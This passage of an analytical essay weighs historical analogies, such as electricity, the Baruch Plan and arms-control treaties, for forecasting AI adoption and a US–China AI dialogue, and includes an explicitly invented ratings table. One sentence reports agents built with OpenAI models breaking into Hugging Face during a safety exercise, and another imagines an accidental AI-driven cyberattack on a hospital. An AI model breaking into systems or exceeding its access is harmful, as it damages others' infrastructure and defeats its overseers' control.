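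Wagener (2025), in *2025 Survey of Product Impact in the Connected Economy*, a report for an association of technology companies, claims that each general-purpose technology has spread faster than the one before. If that's right, the second condition fails in a predictable direction, and a forecaster should raise the q borrowed from past products. But the trend rests on three data points (the computer, the internet and generative AI), and the first can shift by four years depending on which computer is counted. The trend may also reflect falling costs of entry rather than stronger imitation. In that case it can't continue for long, because generative AI is already free to try.

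The older technologies are perhaps more useful for estimating the upper limit of adoption. Internet use in the United States rose from 20% to 60% in about five years, then took two more decades to reach 90%. Computer use was 70% when the survey last measured it in 2003. If generative AI follows either path from its current 61%, the share of adults who use it will grow slowly.

### Electricity and the case for slow diffusion

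In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, and electricity is their main example. Factories gained little for nearly forty years after the first central power station opened. Owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little. The large gains came after owners rebuilt their factories around production lines, retrained workers and reorganised management. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI, because people and institutions limit the pace more than the technology does, especially where errors are dangerous. They also object to comparing AI's adoption with that of computers, because the comparison ignores hours of use and the high price of a computer.

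One argument against forecasting AI adoption from electricity is that electricity needed wires, motors and new buildings, whereas AI models reach users over existing networks and devices. Bick and colleagues argue similarly that low costs may let generative AI spread more rapidly. The adoption figures support this argument for first use. Within two years, 45% of American adults had used generative AI, which a forecaster would not have expected from the history of electricity.

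But those figures don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which depends mainly on whether organisations must be rebuilt before AI makes much difference to them, not on how soon people try a chatbot. Some evidence supports their view. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Equitable Growth, 2026), by the team behind the worker survey, reports that 16.8% of medical secretaries and administrative assistants use AI, although 61% would be expected from a common measure of what AI can do. It names privacy rules and the consequences of errors as likely obstacles to using AI with sensitive records. *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (The Tribune, 2026) describes a survey of 2,473 small-business owners, in which 86% used AI but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. The owners were all alumni of a Goldman Sachs training programme, so both percentages are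 probably higher than among small businesses generally.

Electricity is still a single case, and Narayanan and Kapoor selected it because it illustrates their argument. The forty-year figure comes from a period when each factory's new layout required physical construction. The case better supports a forecast that reorganisation will take time than a forecast that it will take forty years.

### Trying it, using it and gaining from it

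Much of this dispute goes away once the forecaster specifies what is being forecast. Free apps may be the best guide to how many people try AI. The office computer looks more suitable for forecasting how much work people do with AI, since workers had to learn what the computer was good for.

Workers use AI much less intensively than one would expect from the headline figures. According to the Harvard tracker, workers spent 5.3% of all working hours using generative AI in August 2026. Allen reports that 41% of workers used it for their jobs in November 2025 but only 12% used it daily. Both shares had grown by just over 30% in a year, so daily use had not caught up. According to the worker survey, more than 80% of occupations have at least one worker in five using AI, but fewer than 3% of job tasks have a majority of workers using it.

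Workers may come to use generative AI for more of their tasks over time. Those who have used it for at least six months use it for more tasks than newer users do, which the researchers interpret as the result of learning, though keen users may simply have started earlier. In either case, the Bass model offers little help, because it forecasts how many people adopt a product, not how much they use it afterwards.

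The economic effect is further behind. @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026) describes a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, conducted from November 2025 to January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, and 89% reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected productivity to rise by 1.4% over the next three. Workers report larger benefits. The Harvard tracker's estimate of time saved is 2.1% of all working hours, up from 1.4% in its first surveys in late 2024, but employees who save time do not necessarily produce more.

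The electricity analogy predicts small effects at this stage, but so does the more optimistic view that firms are only now learning to use a product that barely existed in 2022. The two views predict different effects later. If productivity rises strongly within the next few years without most firms reorganising, electricity was the wrong model. The case for the electricity analogy becomes much stronger if daily use becomes common and productivity still barely moves.

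## Whether decisions about AI and its capabilities can be forecast from past cases

Adoption curves describe how millions of people take up a product, but many forecasts about AI concern other things, such as whether two governments will sign a treaty or whether an AI system will be able to run a chemistry laboratory by 2030. Signing a treaty is a decision by a few parties who want different things, so it resembles the disputes in the conflict experiment. Whether an AI system will be able to run a laboratory depends on how fast the technology improves, and past cases may be much less useful for forecasting that.

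### Decisions about AI

In the conflict experiment, experts chose from a short list of outcomes. Structured analogies were most accurate when the expert knew at least two past cases and had direct experience of the closest one (60% correct, against 46% overall).

Forecasters can usually make a short list of the possible outcomes of a decision about AI. For example, a legislature may pass, amend or drop a bill, and a company may release a model on schedule, late or not at all. Past cases are also easy to find, because governments have long regulated dangerous technologies.

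Direct experience is harder to find because the best-known arms-control treaties are old. A diplomat who was 30 when the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the nuclear test ban in 1963 would be 93 in 2026. Historians may understand those negotiations better than the participants did, but in the conflict experiment, experts who knew their closest case only indirectly did little better than unaided experts. Negotiators of more recent deals are still working, so an administrator who insisted on direct experience would end up with recent cases, even if older ones were more similar.

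Forecasts about AI policy also tend to look further ahead. Talks in the nurses' dispute were due to resume the next day, but a treaty might take five years, and elections could replace the decision-makers in that time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) cites a suggestion that geopolitical events can be forecast only about five years ahead.

### Which past cases people use

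*AI is Like…* (Maas, 2023) lists 55 analogies that people use for AI in policy debates. Most do not help forecasters because they do not refer to past events with known outcomes. Calling AI a brain, a black box or an alien draws attention to particular risks but does not indicate how a vote will go.

A few of the comparisons refer to history. People compare AI with nuclear weapons and electricity, and proposed AI organisations with the International Atomic Energy Agency, the World Trade Organization and the physics laboratory CERN. Maas argues that these institutional comparisons influence whether people think a new organisation is feasible. A judgement about feasibility is a forecast, though the people who make the comparison seldom state it as one.

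Maas objects to careless analogies because every technology has more than one possible analogy, and each favours a different policy. An analogy can also miss an important trait or suggest one that isn't there. For example, some people argue that AI researchers should publish dangerous findings because computer security experts publish software flaws. Publishing a software flaw has traditionally helped defenders because they can then fix it. But if an AI system exploits human weaknesses, a fix may be expensive or impossible.

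Maas does not want policymakers to give up analogies, only to choose them more deliberately, and structured analogies have the same purpose.

One of his examples comes close to a test of forecasting from past cases. Campaigners helped win bans on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines by drawing attention to the terrible injuries these weapons caused. The same approach did less for the campaign against autonomous weapons, or "killer robots". A forecaster who relied on the two earlier bans would have been too optimistic about a ban on autonomous weapons, at least up to 2023. However, this is a single decision, and both earlier weapons had a narrower military use.

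The most discussed case is the Baruch Plan of 1946, a United States proposal for an international authority to control atomic energy. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study the years from 1944 to 1951 for lessons about governing other powerful technologies. They find that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens humanity's existence, but warn that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". According to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, a 2026 blog post that applies the case to AI, the Soviet Union demanded changes, and negotiations continued until the Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949. The IAEA, which is much weaker than the proposed authority, followed in 1957.

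American officials had used the Baruch Plan as a guide before. The foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's study *The Baruch Plan* recommended the plan's lessons to the negotiators preparing for SALT II, the second round of US–Soviet talks on limiting nuclear arsenals. Both leaders signed the resulting treaty in 1979, but the US Senate never ratified it. Even with hindsight, it is hard to say whether the plan's failure in 1946 was a good guide to that outcome.

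A common objection to the nuclear comparison, made in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, is that the world had seen atomic bombs destroy two cities before negotiations began, whereas future technologies may cause no such visible harm before governments try to control them. AI has already caused some alarm. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. But the break-in did far less visible harm than the bombing of Hiroshima, so the objection still has force. It suggests that strict control of AI will have less support than the Baruch Plan, which failed.

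Campaigners often use these cases to give advice rather than to make predictions. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, concludes from the Baruch Plan that countries resist giving up sovereignty, and from the SALT agreements that bitter rivals can still cooperate. It then recommends ways to make it politically easier for countries to give up control. Even a single, unusual case can be a good source of such advice. Forecasting whether governments will take the advice requires knowing how often similar proposals have succeeded.

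### The US–China dialogue as a worked example

In September 2026 President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the dialogue was to meet by November. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry also announced a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, later said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026).

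Suppose an administrator wants to know whether the dialogue will lead to a legally binding agreement on AI by the end of 2031. The possible outcomes are a binding agreement, new commitments that are not legally binding, or nothing new. Only new commitments count because a non-binding one may already exist. On 20 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times).

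Three past cases might appear on an expert's form:

- The test ban of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It was a binding treaty.
- The biological weapons convention of 1972 prohibited developing and stockpiling such weapons. It was also binding, but it had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly kept a large weapons programme.
- In the cyber agreement of 2015, Xi and President Barack Obama said that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer for commercial gain. It was a political commitment with no legal force.

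The ratings below are invented. They illustrate how the procedure works and are not a forecast.

| Past case | Implied outcome | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 test ban | Binding | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 1972 biological weapons convention | Binding | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 2015 cyber agreement | Not binding | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Forecast from the highest-rated case | | Binding | Not binding | Binding |

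Expert A thinks two leading powers' shared fear of a catastrophe matters most. Expert B gives more weight to the fact that the 2015 agreement involved the same two countries and also concerned software. Expert C thinks the difficulty of checking compliance is decisive, and so rates the biological and cyber cases equally. The tie goes to a binding agreement because the two treaties have a total rating of 9, against 6 for the cyber agreement. If Expert C raised the cyber agreement's rating by one point, the forecast would change.

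All three experts could agree on every historical fact and still give these ratings. The only basis the conflict experiment provides for choosing among them is whether an expert had direct experience, which would probably favour someone who worked on the 2015 agreement.

The choice of cases matters as much as the ratings. Under a rule that adds up the ratings, all three experts would forecast a binding agreement, mainly because two of the three cases were treaties. Famous treaties are easier to remember than talks that led nowhere. An expert who added the Baruch Plan and rated it 8 would forecast "nothing new", a result that no set of ratings for the original three cases could produce.

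Other cases match particular parts of the dialogue more closely. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a binding agreement to notify each other of accidents that might detonate a nuclear weapon, which is much like a channel for AI incidents. In 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed in a nonbinding statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is much like Bessent's announcement. So a more careful search for cases does not settle the question either.

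The deadline can also change Expert A's forecast, even if the ratings stay the same. Formal talks on the test ban began in October 1958 and took four years and nine months. At the same pace, the US–China dialogue would produce a treaty around the middle of 2031. With a deadline at the end of 2030, the test ban would instead imply commitments without legal force, because for the first few years the three governments had only an informal halt to testing, which collapsed in 1961.

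The specialists VOA interviewed agree most closely with Expert B. They expect the two countries to discuss incident notification rather than comprehensive rules for AI. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to report to each other.

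Triolo's point is specific to this dialogue, and the fixed rule would ignore it. Ignoring it may make the forecast less accurate, although experts in the conflict experiment usually made worse forecasts when they overruled their own analogies.

Role playing, or simulated interaction, is another option for this question. Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya*, which recommends structured analogies for foreign policy, reports that only two published procedures have forecast conflicts better than guessing. Simulated interaction was the more accurate of the two methods in Green's results. People could play the two delegations in an afternoon, but they would struggle to simulate five years of changing technology.

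### What AI systems will be able to do

The space mission is the topic in the structured analogies experiments most similar to a question about AI capabilities, but that test was too weak to provide much evidence for or against forecasting by analogy.

AI forecasters have not shown much interest in structured analogies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked specialists which methods researchers should use to forecast AI progress. Of the 32 people they invited, 15 took part and 12 of them rated the suggestions. These included the Delphi method, prediction markets and forecasting tournaments, but not structured analogies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also wrote that little work had compared judgmental methods on questions about AI, and that it was unclear whether results from other subjects would carry over to technology.

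Role playing received the second-lowest average rating for importance, 2.91 out of 5, despite its success in forecasting conflicts. The low rating makes sense because forecasting how well a program will write software involves no roles for people to act out, as they can in a negotiation.

Extending a trend scored much higher, at 4.07. In the 1995 first edition of their AI textbook, Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the best human players in 1997. They were extending a trend within chess. Using chess to predict when AI will overtake mathematicians would be an analogy, and it would work only if progress in both fields had similar causes.

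Questions about capabilities could in principle meet the conditions of the conflict experiment. Listing the possible outcomes is the hardest part, because forecasters have often asked about broad ideas such as "high-level machine intelligence", and nobody has a way to measure progress towards them. A narrower question about the score on a particular test could offer five or six ranges to choose from. Earlier milestones in AI could serve as past cases, and many of the researchers behind them are available as experts. AI Impacts, a research organisation, has studied technologies that suddenly jumped ahead of their earlier trend. A forecaster could use cases like these as a comparison class to estimate how often jumps happen.

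But meeting the conditions would probably help less than it did with conflicts. Someone who built a chess program knows a lot about chess programs, but may have learned little from it about systems that work differently.

Forecasts of what AI will cause usually involve both capabilities and decisions. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, gave VOA the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. For that to happen, a system must be able to carry out the attack, a company must run it without adequate safeguards, and the hospital must have weak defences. A forecaster could estimate the system's capability from trends in test results and use past accidents to judge how companies and hospitals behave. The forecast would still be rough, but each method would suit the part it was used to estimate.

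### Whether AI is too new for analogies

Some people would reject all these comparisons, arguing that AI differs too much from anything before it. This objection has some merit. Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider AI's potential impact broader than that of biotechnology or nanotechnology, and they argue that its many changing applications make its progress harder to model than progress in other fields.

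The objection is much weaker for decisions, because a new technology does not necessarily produce a new kind of decision. Atomic bombs were at least as new in 1946 as AI is now, yet the Soviet Union resisted the Baruch Plan for familiar reasons. It did not want foreign inspectors on its territory and did not trust an American promise to disarm later. Governments negotiating over AI have similar worries about inspections and falling behind. AI also becomes less new every year, and each law or agreement about it adds a past case that forecasters can use.

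The conflict experiment provides very little evidence on this point. Only the steel case was mainly about whether to adopt a new technology. Structured analogies barely helped there, but they also helped little in several conflicts that involved no new technology, so novelty may not be the reason.

The procedure has a weakness when a target is really new. The rule bases the forecast on the highest-rated case, whether that case is rated 2 out of 10 or 9. An administrator could set a minimum rating in advance and use another method when no case reaches it. Researchers would have to test where to set that minimum.

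Forecasters would probably still use analogies if told to avoid them. According to a Rockefeller Foundation essay on how people imagine AI, we tend to look for familiar past situations when we face something new, as American officials did over Vietnam. A forecaster who claims to use no analogy may be relying on an unstated one, which others cannot examine.

If a question about AI does not meet the conditions of the conflict experiment, the experiment's results support neither analogies nor unaided judgment for it. Green and Armstrong conclude that decision makers have no good grounds for relying on unaided judgment to forecast conflicts, according to INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*. Gruetzemacher and colleagues judge that most earlier forecasts of AI progress were not very effective, and many of those came from expert opinion. Where a good measure exists, a trend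 is the better alternative to an analogy, as it was for chess. Without such a measure, a forecaster who rejects analogies has less information and should be less confident.
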